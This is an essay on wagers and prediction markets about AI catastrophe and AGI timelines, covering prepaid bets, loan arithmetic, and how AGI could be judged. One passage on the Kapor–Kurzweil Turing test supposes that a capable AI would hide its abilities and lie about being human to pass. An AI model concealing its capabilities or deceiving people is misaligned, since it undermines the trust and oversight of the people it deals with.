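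Grilo worked out how reliable Colbourn had to be. His own savings were in a fund of global shares, and such shares had returned about 5% a year after inflation since 1900. Over 3.67 years that would turn €1 into €1.20. The bet would turn €1 into €2 if Colbourn paid in full, so Grilo needed to expect at least 1.20/2, or 60%, of the money. He actually expected about 90% of the possible benefit, and estimated that the bet would raise an extra $8,720 for animals. (He got this by subtracting the original €10,000. If he would otherwise have invested the money and donated €12,000 later, the gain is nearer $6,500.)

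The 60% also means that the bet proves little about Grilo's opinion of AI. He only had to put the combined chance of extinction and of Colbourn failing to pay below 40%. He thought extinction was almost impossible, so nearly all the risk he allowed for was that Colbourn would be alive but not pay.

By the same arithmetic, Colbourn needed a credence in extinction of more than 40% if he had no other way to raise the money and discounted the future at 5%. His credence was about that high, as he told readers that he saw a 50% chance of never having to repay. But he also expected his investments in start-ups and cryptocurrency to more than double over the period if the world survived. An investor who expects that can profit from borrowing at 21% even without a catastrophe, so his threshold for q drops to zero.

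He also accepted because he thought $10,000 given to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than $19,000 given at the end of 2027. He wrote in the comments on Grilo's post that his "major motivation is signalling", meaning that he wanted to show how seriously he took the danger and dare people who dismissed it to bet on their opinion. He would have preferred a deadline five years away, but agreed to the end of 2027 so that the first large bet of this kind would go ahead. He had also wanted to bet against someone hostile to his cause, such as an "effective accelerationist" who favors building AI as fast as possible, rather than a fellow donor.

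One commenter thought it slightly harmful for people to accept a bad financial deal, present it as a test of belief, and make up the loss in publicity. If many bettors do this, others learn less from anyone's bets. Colbourn replied that he didn't think he was losing money. Either way, his written statements are better evidence of his credence than the €20,000 is, because he stated a number and the bet is compatible with almost any.

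In April 2026 Colbourn made a smaller bet with Caplan. Caplan paid $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by January 1, 2030 (Caplan, 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). The deadline is the same as in Yudkowsky's bet, but the loan is more than nine years shorter, so the real return is again about 21% a year, compared with 5.5% for Yudkowsky's. Caplan wrote that the terms had improved for him, but that anyone who expected doom should think he was more likely to lose than in 2017, since AI had advanced faster than most people expected. He also wrote that he had never met a "doomer" who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, though he thought people who took their pessimism seriously obviously would.

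### The loan objection

Caplan's remark about borrowing raises a difficulty for his own bets. Under Caplan's 2017 post, the economist Scott Sumner asked whether he would have to pay back his mortgage if the world ended. He wouldn't, so anyone who owes money already has the believer's side of a prepaid bet on extinction, since they have the money now and must repay it only if the world survives.

Zach Stein-Perlman applied this to Colbourn in a comment on Grilo's post. Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI, and, if the world survived, paid back about €15,000 four years later instead of €20,000. He would have owed nothing if the world didn't survive.

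The objection holds whatever the bettor's credence. Colbourn said he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10% a year. At that rate, a €10,000 loan grows to about €14,200 over 3.67 years, so the bet costs him €5,800 more than the loan if the world survives. The true difference is larger, because the €20,000 rises with inflation and the loan doesn't. If the world ends, he pays nothing either way. His credence q changes only the probability that he has to pay the extra €5,800, so he should prefer the loan whether q is 1% or 99%. The bet is better only if its implied interest rate is lower than the loan's.

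A prepaid bet on something that people survive is different. Suppose the payments were the same, but Colbourn didn't have to repay Grilo if AI could do a software engineer's job by the end of 2027. Colbourn would still owe a bank €14,200 in that case, so taking the bet instead of the loan would mean risking €5,800 to save €14,200. That is an ordinary bet at odds of about 2.4 to 1, and with v = 1 it makes sense above a credence of 29%.

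So a prepaid bet is a loan plus an ordinary bet, and the formula for v still applies to the bet. Like any loan, prepayment gives the believer money while they can use it. But someone who expects extinction still has nothing to win from the bet, because v is zero if they are right.

In *How can I bet on short timelines*, Kokotajlo concluded that he would do better with a low-interest loan than with a bet at any odds, even one paid in advance. He had already accepted a prepaid bet, which he considered strictly worse than getting $100 now and paying back about $130 in 2035.

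Defenders of these bets reply that many people can't get the loan. Colbourn had no steady income, and a bank had refused him a mortgage for that reason despite his assets. Another commenter on Kokotajlo's question, Andy Jones, observed that lenders rarely advance much more than a borrower can offer as security, because they can't tell a person with a brilliant forecast from any other gambler. Grilo argued that people should borrow from banks first, until the terms get as bad as those of the available bets, and then do both. This is sound, and it means that some bets can still be evidence of belief. If a person has used up all cheaper credit and has no other motive, then borrowing at 21% does suggest a high q. Colbourn hadn't reached that point, though. He worried that the rate on his crypto loan might go above 15%, but even at 15% he would have owed about €16,700. The loan would also have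 tied up his cryptocurrency and exposed it to a forced sale if prices fell, and avoiding that may have been worth something to him.

Colbourn's better reply was that the bet brought publicity. A public bet attracts more discussion than a personal loan, and he said it would be a win if the attention persuaded even one more person to take the danger as seriously as he did. On that view, the extra €5,800 or more paid for publicity. Sumner had allowed for this in 2017, when he wrote that a disguised loan was fine if the purpose was for two well-known thinkers to go on record.

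The argument that donations matter more now is a weaker defense. It gives Colbourn a reason to get money to PauseAI quickly, but borrowed money would have arrived just as fast.

Even if Caplan's missing spendthrifts existed, their borrowing would not show whether they expected AGI to go well or badly. A reader of *Betting on AI risk*, an essay on how investors might trade on AI doom, pointed out that people should borrow as much as possible whether they expect AGI to kill everyone or to make everyone rich. The debt would disappear in the first case and be trivial to repay in the second.

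### The money has to come from somewhere

A prepaid bet also shares a problem with an ordinary loan. A believer who intends to repay in 2028 has to keep enough money to do so, and can't spend that money in 2026.

Someone with €30,000 who is certain that the world will end before the deadline can spend all of it if they don't bet. Under Grilo's terms, they receive €10,000 and have €40,000, but they must keep €20,000 in reserve, so they can spend only €20,000. The bet costs them €10,000 of spending in the only years they expect to have. If they spend the reserve too, the bet does help them, but the other side won't be paid if it wins. A commenter under Grilo's post argued that a bet on doom can't be good for you unless you plan to spend everything before you would have to pay it back.

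Yudkowsky made a version of this argument to Colbourn, whose reply, the best available, was that he wasn't certain of doom. He thought there was about a 50% chance of surviving the next five years, so he planned to keep roughly half of his wealth for the long term anyway and could repay the bet from that. A worker can also promise to repay from wages earned after the deadline, and a homeowner from a house they would never have sold. The objection is strongest against people who are nearly sure of doom, since they have the least reason to save, so prepaid bets are better suited to people who are moderately worried.

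The lender has to consider whether someone who expects AI to end the world will repay. One reader told Caplan that Yudkowsky's credit risk was probably tied to his belief in AI catastrophe and would need watching as 2030 approached. Another, commenting on Grilo's post, said it would be rational for someone who expected the end within four years to spend all the money and worry about their reputation only in the unlikely event that they survived. Colbourn angrily rejected this, saying that the world had got into such danger because people burned the commons for short-term gain. Grilo trusted Colbourn partly because his motives were charitable, but such trust is harder to establish between strangers.

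### Collateral and gift deeds

Security for the repayment would help the lender, but most kinds leave the borrower worse off. If Colbourn had put €20,000 into escrow to receive €10,000, he would have had less to give PauseAI than before. Automatic contracts that hold cryptocurrency have the same problem, and they need a deposit well above the debt because the currency's price may fall sharply. A house is better security because its owner can keep living in it or renting it out. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 secured by a rental house, but he had been told that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract.

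A conditional gift deed is meant to make the promise more binding by not calling it a wager. The Effective Altruism Forum user bruce (2025) published a template in *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, after making such an arrangement with Colbourn in March 2025. The user gave $5,000 to PauseAI US. Colbourn promised to give $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, if more than a billion humans were alive on each date.

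The multiple is 1.5, lower than Grilo's 2, but the first payment comes so early that the return is again roughly 20% a year. A donor who doesn't receive that payment also learns about the problem eighteen months before the larger sum is due. bruce didn't claim that the deed would hold up in court, only that it was the easiest option to arrange. Even a deed that a court would enforce doesn't answer the loan objection, because it makes Colbourn a safer borrower without giving him anything to gain from being right.

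### Settling every two years

Another approach is to settle the bet in stages, so that most of the money changes hands while it is still useful. In *Tamay's Shortform*, Tamay Besiroglu (2022) proposed a procedure in which two people bet on a distant event and, after five years, each privately reports their current odds to a trusted intermediary, who announces both at once. Either person may then end the bet, and the payout depends on how far the average of the two reports has moved from the odds they first agreed on. To keep the reports honest, each person must accept a further, substantial bet at the odds they have just reported.

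For example, a believer and a skeptic might trade a $1,000 contract on AGI by 2040 at a price of 20%. Five years later, the believer reports a probability of 60% and the skeptic 20%. The average is 40%, which is 20 percentage points above the original price, so the skeptic pays the believer $200 without either having to wait for AGI.

Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett soon offered a public bet that could use the procedure, with two-year contracts. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they bet up to $1,000 that AI would reach no more than one of seven milestones by a set date. They offered even odds for 2026, or 3 to 1 in their own favor for 2030. One reader asked what there was to win, since nobody would care about the bet once AGI had arrived. Another complained that a believer who took the 2030 version would lock up money for eight years to earn 33%, or about 3.7% a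 year, which is less than the expected return on an index fund. Two-year contracts partly solve both problems, though the first only if AGI takes longer than two years.

The procedure also has weaknesses. The commenter Dagon saw no reason to expect two people who think each other irrational to move closer to the truth without an event to test them. Another commenter, MichaelStJules, pointed out that money could change hands even if nobody had learned anything. If the believer's credence was 50% from the start and the skeptic's 15%, and they agreed on a price of 20%, their first honest reports would average 32.5%. The believer would collect $125 on the $1,000 contract only because the original price was nearer to the skeptic's view. Besiroglu replied that lopsided odds favor one side in any bet. That is true, but the payout in an ordinary bet eventually depends on whether the event happens.

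The compulsory second bet makes the value of money after AGI matter again. A believer with a credence of 50% and a v of 0.25 is indifferent between buying and selling a contract on AGI at a price of 20%. If they report 50%, the skeptic can make them buy more contracts at a price of 50%, far more than the contracts are worth to them. The rule is meant to enforce honesty, but it gives them a reason to report a number closer to 20%. They can ignore this only if they expect to settle the second and third bets early too.

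### Betting on earlier signs

The most direct remedy is to bet on something that should happen before the value of money changes. Barnett and Besiroglu defended their offer this way, saying that their milestones fell well short of AGI. Grilo took the same approach in 2025, betting the superforecaster David Manheim $2,000 that US unemployment in 2027 would be below 8%. If Manheim wins, money will still be useful, and may matter more than usual to anyone who has lost a job. The loan objection doesn't apply either, since banks still collect debts when unemployment is high.

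Believers could also bet on events that would make survival more likely, such as a government moratorium on large AI data centers. They would then win in a world where they expect to be around to spend the money. But the odds they accept could differ from their actual forecast. Someone might give a moratorium a 20% chance, and expect an 80% chance of surviving with one and 40% without. A dollar is worth twice as much to this person if the moratorium passes, so they should be willing to pay up to 33 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it does. An observer who ignored this difference in value would think they gave the moratorium a 33% chance.

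Investors can also use financial markets to bet on the events leading up to a catastrophe. *Betting on AI risk* suggests put options, which gain value when share prices fall, or trades that pay when markets become more volatile. These work only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to take the profit. The same condition limits what interest rates can show about the market's view of AGI. A believer who is right about the danger may also run out of money before others notice it.

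The essay began with the suspicion that people who predict doom and don't trade on it are making excuses, but its author came to a different view while writing. Someone who expects AI to look ordinary until the day it kills everyone has no earlier sign to bet on, so no market or friendly wager can pay them for being right. They can stake their reputation, or trade in effort instead of money. Kokotajlo proposed that people with longer timelines spend five years acting as if his were correct, after which he would act as if theirs were.

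## How can a bet decide whether AGI has arrived?

It is harder to establish whether AGI has arrived than whether Greg Colbourn is alive in January 2028, and people are already arguing about it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era." Days later Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI models run on, also said that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). The research firm Forrester agreed, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, because Astra met a definition it had published 13 months earlier. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, chose the term "proto-AGI". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition or a test.

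It is hard to write terms for a bet on AGI that are easy to judge and that only AGI could meet. A score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, is easy to check. According to AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. But ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, warns that even a near-perfect score doesn't prove AGI. "AI that can do most intellectual work" is much closer to what people usually mean by AGI, but to apply it a judge would have to compare the AI with people in thousands of jobs.

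The wrong person may win if the terms can be met without AGI, which favors the believer, or if AGI can arrive without meeting them, which favors the doubter. Suppose someone gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the deadline. They expect AI to meet the terms in 80% of the cases where AGI arrives and 20% of the cases where it doesn't. By their estimate, the believer's chance of winning is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%, and their bets will depend on that number, not on the 30%.

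### The Kapor–Kurzweil test

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The money goes to a charity the winner chooses. When Alan Turing described the test in 1950, he did not specify how long the conversations should last or how skilled the judges should be, so the bettors wrote their own rules, published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002).

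Three judges each hold two-hour text conversations with four candidates, a computer and three humans the judges don't know, for a total of 24 hours. Each judge then labels every candidate human or machine and ranks the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must be at least as high as those of two of the three humans. A committee of three appoints the judges and writes the detailed procedures. Kurzweil and Kapor (or people they name) fill two seats and choose someone with a middle position for the third.

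Even these published rules don't specify how many rounds the computer has to pass, though a session must include at least three rounds of interviews and voting. Suppose the computer is so convincing that the judges can only rank the candidates at random, and each judge labels the lowest-ranked one a machine. The computer then has a 56% chance of passing a given round, which gives it a 92% chance of passing at least one of three rounds but only an 18% chance of passing all three. The number of passes the committee requires could therefore affect the result more than any further improvement in the computer.

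A superhuman AI could also fail the Turing test by not seeming human. If it instantly answers a hard question in organic chemistry and then another in Hungarian law, the judges will know it is an AI. Under the rules, the computer is supposed to respond in as human a way as possible and may invent a life story, so it would have to hide its abilities. A capable AI could presumably do so if it were willing. But one commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on a similar test, argued that nobody would train an AI to lie well enough, so Kurzweil should lose under the literal terms of the bet.

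The same commenter thought Kapor could fairly claim victory over a machine that was obviously smarter than the judges, because Kapor had always argued that imitating a human precisely is very difficult, and because Turing knew his test was biased against the machine. This seems right as a reading of the bet, but it makes a failed test poor evidence that AGI hasn't arrived. The two men can change the rules if the rules don't serve Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. But both have to agree, so as long as Kapor is available, he can veto a change that would make him lose.

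Passing wouldn't prove that AGI has arrived either, since a two-hour chat doesn't test whether an AI can run a six-month project. It would still be much harder than passing the Turing tests that AI has already passed. A Manifold trader cited an experiment in which participants took GPT-4.5 for the real person 73% of the time, but those conversations lasted five minutes.

Small differences in the test also change the forecasts. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance on Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). On a similar question, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), the median forecast was May 2029, which implies a chance only a little above 50% by the same deadline. Some of the gap may be because different people answered, but someone who bet on "the Turing test" without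 specifying the version could easily misjudge the odds.

### Ten tasks and a panel

Marcus and Brundage have a 10-to-1 bet that runs to the end of 2027. They agreed that an AI doing eight of their ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality, and the AI doesn't have to pretend to be human. Both men must approve the judges, who may consult anyone and take months to decide.

The judges have to decide whether a task is technically feasible by the deadline at a modest cost. Marcus and Brundage suggest $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. An ability can therefore count even if no company has demonstrated it. The AI may be somewhat tailored to a task, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count.

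The mathematics task is the closest to being settled. The AI originally had to convert arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, the bettors limited the task to proofs that rest on existing libraries of formal mathematics or need only limited further reading to connect to them. The AI must succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. According to AGI Society's summary of OpenAI's account, an internal model generated the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. A system that can do that should be able to handle ordinary papers. But a system that succeeds on 95% of papers has only a 36% chance of getting all 20 right. The bettors also left the limit on further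 reading "TBA".

AI can probably also do the task about novels, which is to read a new one and answer questions about the plot and the characters' motives, including things the text only implies. Current models can take in a whole novel at once and discuss it in detail, and in January 2025 forecasters on Metaculus already gave AI a 99% chance of doing this task before 2030. The film task is similar, except that the AI must also "know when to laugh".

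Another task is to master almost any new video game within minutes or hours. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, which is strong evidence that it can learn unfamiliar rules quickly. The benchmark's puzzles are simpler than most commercial games, so a judge could reasonably ask for more evidence.

Three tasks require the judges to both check facts and form opinions. The AI must write legal briefs, write short biographies and obituaries, and produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who may not be a programmer. Anyone can check whether a cited case exists, but readers may disagree about whether a brief is persuasive or an obituary is as good as those in the *New York Times*. AI can write programs of this length, but few human programs are bug-free, so the judges will have to decide how many bugs to allow.

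The last three are a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay and a "paradigm-shifting" discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human involvement. The Navier–Stokes proof makes the discovery much more plausible than it was in 2024, but the judges would have to accept mathematics as science and decide whether the proof shifted a paradigm. Judgments of the book and screenplay would depend on taste. *hurtling through 2026*, a review of one person's forecasts, includes a milestone with the same problem: an original text adventure as good as its author's favorite, *Counterfeit Monkey*. Two AI models agreed that AI hadn't reached it, but a reader who dislikes *Counterfeit Monkey* might set a lower standard.

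Brundage can miss two tasks and still win, so if AI does the other seven, he needs only one of these three. Suppose each has a 30% chance of satisfying the panel. If the three verdicts are independent, he has a 66% chance of getting at least one, but if the judges are either generous about all three or strict about all three, his chance is only 30%. The choice of judges may decide the bet. One reader of the announcement told Marcus he had got a good deal, since very few humans could do any of the three. Brundage could lose even if AI met most definitions of AGI.

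Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called Astra impressive but said the key question was how robust its abilities were. He also wrote that it would be great to see whether Astra could make progress on the ten tasks. The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes him as saying of these tasks, "No AI to date has succeeded on any, AFAIK." This is hard to reconcile with what models can now do with a novel or a proof, unless he means that nobody has formally run the tests. If so, his standard is stricter than that of the bet, which depends only on what is feasible.

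### Leaving the ruling to Metaculus

Bettors who don't want to recruit a panel can let a forecasting website decide. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, Nathan Helm-Burger offered to stake $1,000 against $100 on AGI within five years, with Metaculus's question about the "first general AI system" as the test. This saves a lot of drafting and lets both sides see what other people expect under the same rules.

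Metaculus has two main definitions. For "weakly general" AI, one system must pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for convincing text conversation. It must also score at least 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to, do well on the SAT's mathematics section, and learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. It should be able to explain its answers or report on its progress in the game, to ensure that it is one system. In September 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was still open, with a median forecast of April 2027.

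The test scores are easy to check, but together they fall far short of most people's idea of AGI. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the conversation is the hardest of the four requirements because it is the only one where people are trying to make the AI fail. The other requirements can cause trouble simply because nobody has much reason to test a modern model on a 1980s video game. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the single-system rule. Another refused to bet because the outcome depended on the agreement of "industry experts", whom the trader considered biased.

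The strong version, which Helm-Burger chose, is closer to AGI and harder to judge. The AI has to pass the benchmarks, build the model car, and get through a two-hour test with judges who may send it images and audio as well as text. Under the wording that Longterm Wiki reproduces, one demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators think the test was well designed. The robotics requirement could delay a ruling until years after AI had taken over office work. On the other hand, a rigid system unable to learn anything really new might pass. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance that the definition is too weak at 76%, but there are only seven of them, and the creator will settle the market by deciding whether the winning system feels like AGI.

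A bet that relies on Metaculus depends on the site surviving and ruling in time. Its weak AGI question doesn't close until January 1, 2200. If a system qualifies in December 2029 and the administrators confirm it in March 2030, two people whose bet has a deadline at the end of 2029 will disagree about who won. They can avoid this by agreeing that the date of the achievement counts and allowing, say, six months for the ruling. They also need another way to settle the bet in case the site closes or declares the question ambiguous.

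### Waiting for a press release

Real-money markets mostly avoid defining AGI by taking bets on whether a company will announce it. On Kalshi, a US exchange, one contract pays if any company officially announces before a given date that it has achieved AGI. The announcement must "explicitly state that the company has achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI, and terms such as "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" don't count. The company must also be prominent enough for at least two of the listed business news outlets to cover it. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* shows June 2026 prices of 64% for an announcement before 2029 and 71% before 2030.

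A second Kalshi contract covers only OpenAI. It pays if OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI", with OpenAI itself as the source. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* shows an April 2026 price of 44% for an announcement before 2030, which is 27 points below the price of the broader contract. The two prices are two months apart, but the gap is about what we'd expect, since an exaggerated claim by any one company is enough to settle the broader contract.

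Polymarket, a market that runs on cryptocurrency, uses looser wording. According to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, the contract pays if OpenAI or an official representative "announces that it has created an artificial general intelligence" by December 31, 2026. The main source is official information from OpenAI, but a consensus of credible reporting also counts. In early June, ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* showed a price of 12% and classified the contract as having several sources and no rule for choosing between them. If the outcome is disputed, holders of the cryptocurrency UMA can vote on it.

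The launch of Astra was a good test of these wordings. Huang's statement doesn't satisfy Kalshi's broader contract, because Nvidia didn't claim that it had built AGI. Brockman's is harder to judge, because he is certainly an official representative of OpenAI, and he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." A trader who had bet on an announcement could cite that sentence, but an opponent could reply that "for me personally" makes it Brockman's own opinion and not OpenAI's. Bauschard's view that OpenAI declared an era but didn't officially declare AGI is the better reading. The technology writer M.G. Siegler observed that Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both described the moment as one that people might later recognize as the arrival of AGI. But if OpenAI decides in 2028 that Astra was AGI, that won't help anyone who bet that the announcement would come in 2026.

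Prediction markets have disagreed about whether simpler events than the arrival of AGI took place. Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* describes contracts on who would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl, on which people had traded more than $47 million at Kalshi and $10 million at Polymarket. Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics during the halftime show but had no microphone and didn't audibly sing. Polymarket counted this as a performance, while Kalshi interpreted its own terms more strictly. A dictionary would be less help in deciding what counts as "artificial general intelligence" than in deciding what counts as performing.

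Even a clear announcement reflects what a company wants to say as well as what it has built. Huang profits when customers believe that AI justifies buying more chips, and TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that this was his second such declaration of the year. A company could also have reasons to keep quiet, such as fear of regulation. In September, TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reported an OpenAI executive's forecast that the company would have an internal AGI system by the end of 2026. If OpenAI builds one by then but doesn't announce it until January, the Polymarket contract pays nothing to people who correctly bet that AGI would arrive in time.

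Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by some date, and a company would announce it with 80% probability if it arrives and 40% if it doesn't. A contract that pays out on the announcement should then trade at about 52%. If the announcement comes, the chance that it is true is only 0.24/0.52, or 46%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a price of 71% on Kalshi doesn't mean traders think AGI is 71% likely.

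### Drafting a clause for 2032

Suppose a believer and a doubter draft a bet that reads "The believer wins if AGI exists by 2032." The draft doesn't define AGI, and "by 2032" could mean before the year starts or before it ends.

They could instead write that the believer wins if a major company announces before January 1, 2032 that it has achieved AGI. That fixes the date and makes the outcome easy to check, but the doubter can then lose because of a false marketing claim.

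To prevent that, they could use the Forecasting Research Institute's standard, which requires a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A press release would then not settle the bet. However, because the standard covers every such occupation, the doubter could win by finding an obscure one where the AI falls short, and nobody could afford to test them all.

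After the deadline, the judges could draw 20 occupations at random from a government list and require the AI to match the professional in at least 18. Developers couldn't train the AI for the test because they wouldn't know which occupations would be drawn. An AI that could do 95% of occupations would pass about 92% of the time, and one that could do 80% would pass about 21% of the time. If the AI had to succeed in all 20, even the first AI would usually fail.

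Experts in each occupation could compare the work without knowing which came from the AI. The AI wouldn't have to pass as human, as it would in Kapor and Kurzweil's test, but experts who recognized its style might mark it down. At $5,000 per occupation, the tests would cost $100,000, more than most people stake on a bet. The bettors could agree to run them only if one side asks, with the loser paying, but then a rich bettor could pressure a poorer one into conceding. If the two can't agree to share the cost, it is safer to let the panel rely on published evidence.

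They also have to decide which systems count. If they include unreleased ones, the panel may have to trust a company's claims about a model it can't test. If they exclude them, the doubter wins even when AGI is running inside a laboratory. Most bettors should probably accept the second problem, because the panel can't judge what it can't see. The clause might now read:

> The believer wins if, before January 1, 2032, the public could buy access to one AI system that does non-physical work at least as well as a 90th-percentile professional, for no more than five times the cost. In January 2032 the panel will draw 20 occupations at random from the agreed list. In each, three experts will compare the system's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The system must do at least as well as the professional in at least 18 of the 20. If the bettors don't agree to pay for the test,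 the panel will decide by majority from published evidence. If the panel hasn't ruled by December 31, 2032, the bet is off.

The final sentence protects both sides from waiting forever, but it also gives whoever expects to lose a reason to delay. The bettors should therefore name the panel and its replacements when they sign.

The believer may also object that if AGI arrives in 2028, the money could be worth much less to them by 2032. They could ask for the right to call a test early, as Kurzweil can under his rules if someone pays for it. But each extra test gives the AI another chance to pass by luck. An AI that can do only 80% of occupations has a 21% chance of passing one test and about a 50% chance of passing at least one of three. The doubter should either limit the believer to one early test or raise the pass mark.

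## Can economic statistics settle a bet on AGI?

Some bettors avoid the expense and arguments of testing an AI directly by betting on a proxy, a measurable event that stands in for AGI. Economic statistics are a common choice because governments publish them free on a fixed schedule, and it is hard to dispute whether a number is above 15%. If AI can do most human work, official figures should show output rising sharply or jobs disappearing.

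### Fifteen percent in a year

The August 2026 bet on US growth shows how much drafting a wager needs even when it relies on an official statistic. The economist Benjamin Moll proposed it on X on August 14, and the parties settled the terms within two days. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on explosive growth by the end of 2033, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Moll and Andrew Ho bet against them, staking $40,000 and $200,000 respectively.

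The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person (output adjusted for inflation and divided by population) rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. Growth is still far below that. Total output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter and 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) gives the average since 1947 as 3.1%. Output per person usually grows a little more slowly than total output.

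The terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* compare each quarter with the highest quarter that is at least a year old. Suppose GDP per person peaks at $70,000 in late 2028, falls to $60,000 a year later in a recession, and returns to $70,000 by late 2030. The fast-growth side doesn't win, despite growth of almost 17% in a year, because GDP per person is only level with its old peak. For that side to win, it would have to reach $80,500, which is 34% above the bottom of the recession.

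The rule also excludes slower booms. Two years of 8% growth would take GDP per person from $70,000 to about $81,600, but the peak to beat at the end of the second year would be $75,600, and 8% above that isn't enough.

MacAskill added a clause that only humans count as population. Without it, the fast-growth side could lose the bet during a boom if a government started counting millions of AI systems as residents.

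Another clause covers close calls, because the government revises its estimates. The first estimate of growth in the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4%, and the second was 4.3%. Those are annual rates, so the revision raised the level of output by only about 0.2%, but that could turn growth of 14.9% into 15.1%. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors will wait for the third estimate. If it shows growth above that range, the bet settles at once, and later revisions don't reopen it.

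The bettors also adjust the stakes for consumer prices. This protects the winner against inflation, but it doesn't account for money being worth less to people as they get richer. If a dollar were worth half as much to a bettor by the time he won, he would need a credence above 33%, rather than 20%, to accept odds of 4 to 1. MacAskill wouldn't keep his winnings anyway, because Moll would give the $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

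The contract has no escrow, so nobody has to lock up money for seven years, but the winners can rely only on the losers' reputations for payment. It consists of three separate bets between pairs of people, which limits the damage if someone doesn't pay. However, Ho would owe Albanie and Cohen $100,000 each at the same time.

### Caplan's two bets on world output

Caplan has made two longer bets against rapid growth. The first, described in his *Explosive Growth Bet*, is with Matthew Barnett, who had also offered the bet on seven AI milestones. Barnett wins if, before January 1, 2043, the world's real output in any year exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak. The odds are again 4 to 1. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, uses the same 130% threshold for "explosive" growth and gives it about an even chance of happening this century. Someone who agreed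 with that estimate could still think Barnett's chance of winning by 2043 was below the 20% he needs to break even.

Caplan and Barnett chose to pay in units of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If he lost, Caplan would owe the current value of $2,000 invested in the index in July 2023, and Barnett would owe the value of $500 invested then. Caplan explained that if Barnett is right, $2,000 will be a trivial sum in 2043. If incomes and share prices both rise fourfold, the winner gets four times as many dollars, which makes up for each dollar mattering less. This works better than indexing to consumer prices, provided the companies in the index benefit from the economic boom.

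Barnett argues that people can copy software cheaply and build computers much faster than they can raise children, so a workforce of AIs could grow and improve very quickly. Caplan answers that hundreds of bottlenecks stand in the way, and that politics is the worst. He asks how world output could "more than double in a year" when a building permit can take a decade. But the bet requires a rise of just over 30%, not a doubling, so Caplan may have thought he was safer than he is.

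Caplan's second bet, with Karnofsky, is on whether world output will quadruple or halve by the end of 2044. Caplan will judge what output "conceptually" was, whatever the official number, and has promised to count strange production that statisticians might leave out, such as AIs building things in space for their own purposes. This allows the bet to count a boom missing from official statistics, but it makes one bettor the judge. If either man dies, no money will be owed, but a backup judge will still name a winner.

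Fourfold growth in 20 years means about 7.2% a year, so Karnofsky needs sustained fast growth, while Barnett and MacAskill need only one year of extraordinary growth. If the US and the world both grow 3% a year until 2032 and 12% a year after that, world output passes four times its 2024 level in 2043 and Karnofsky wins. Barnett and MacAskill both lose, even though the growth rate has quadrupled.

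Both of Caplan's bets will probably stay open for years. World output has never grown 30% in a year, and Karnofsky believes his side would have lost over every earlier 20-year period.

### Unemployment and a crash

Grilo's unemployment bet with David Manheim will settle much sooner, in January 2028. To win, Manheim needs the rate to average more than 8% over 2027, and the loser gives to a cause the winner chooses (Grilo, 2025, *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*). Manheim stakes $1,000 against Grilo's $2,000, so he breaks even on average if his chance of winning is one third.

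He is unlikely to win. Unemployment fell to 4% in November 2026, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). If the rate starts 2027 at 4% and climbs steadily, it must pass 12% by December for the year's average to exceed 8%.

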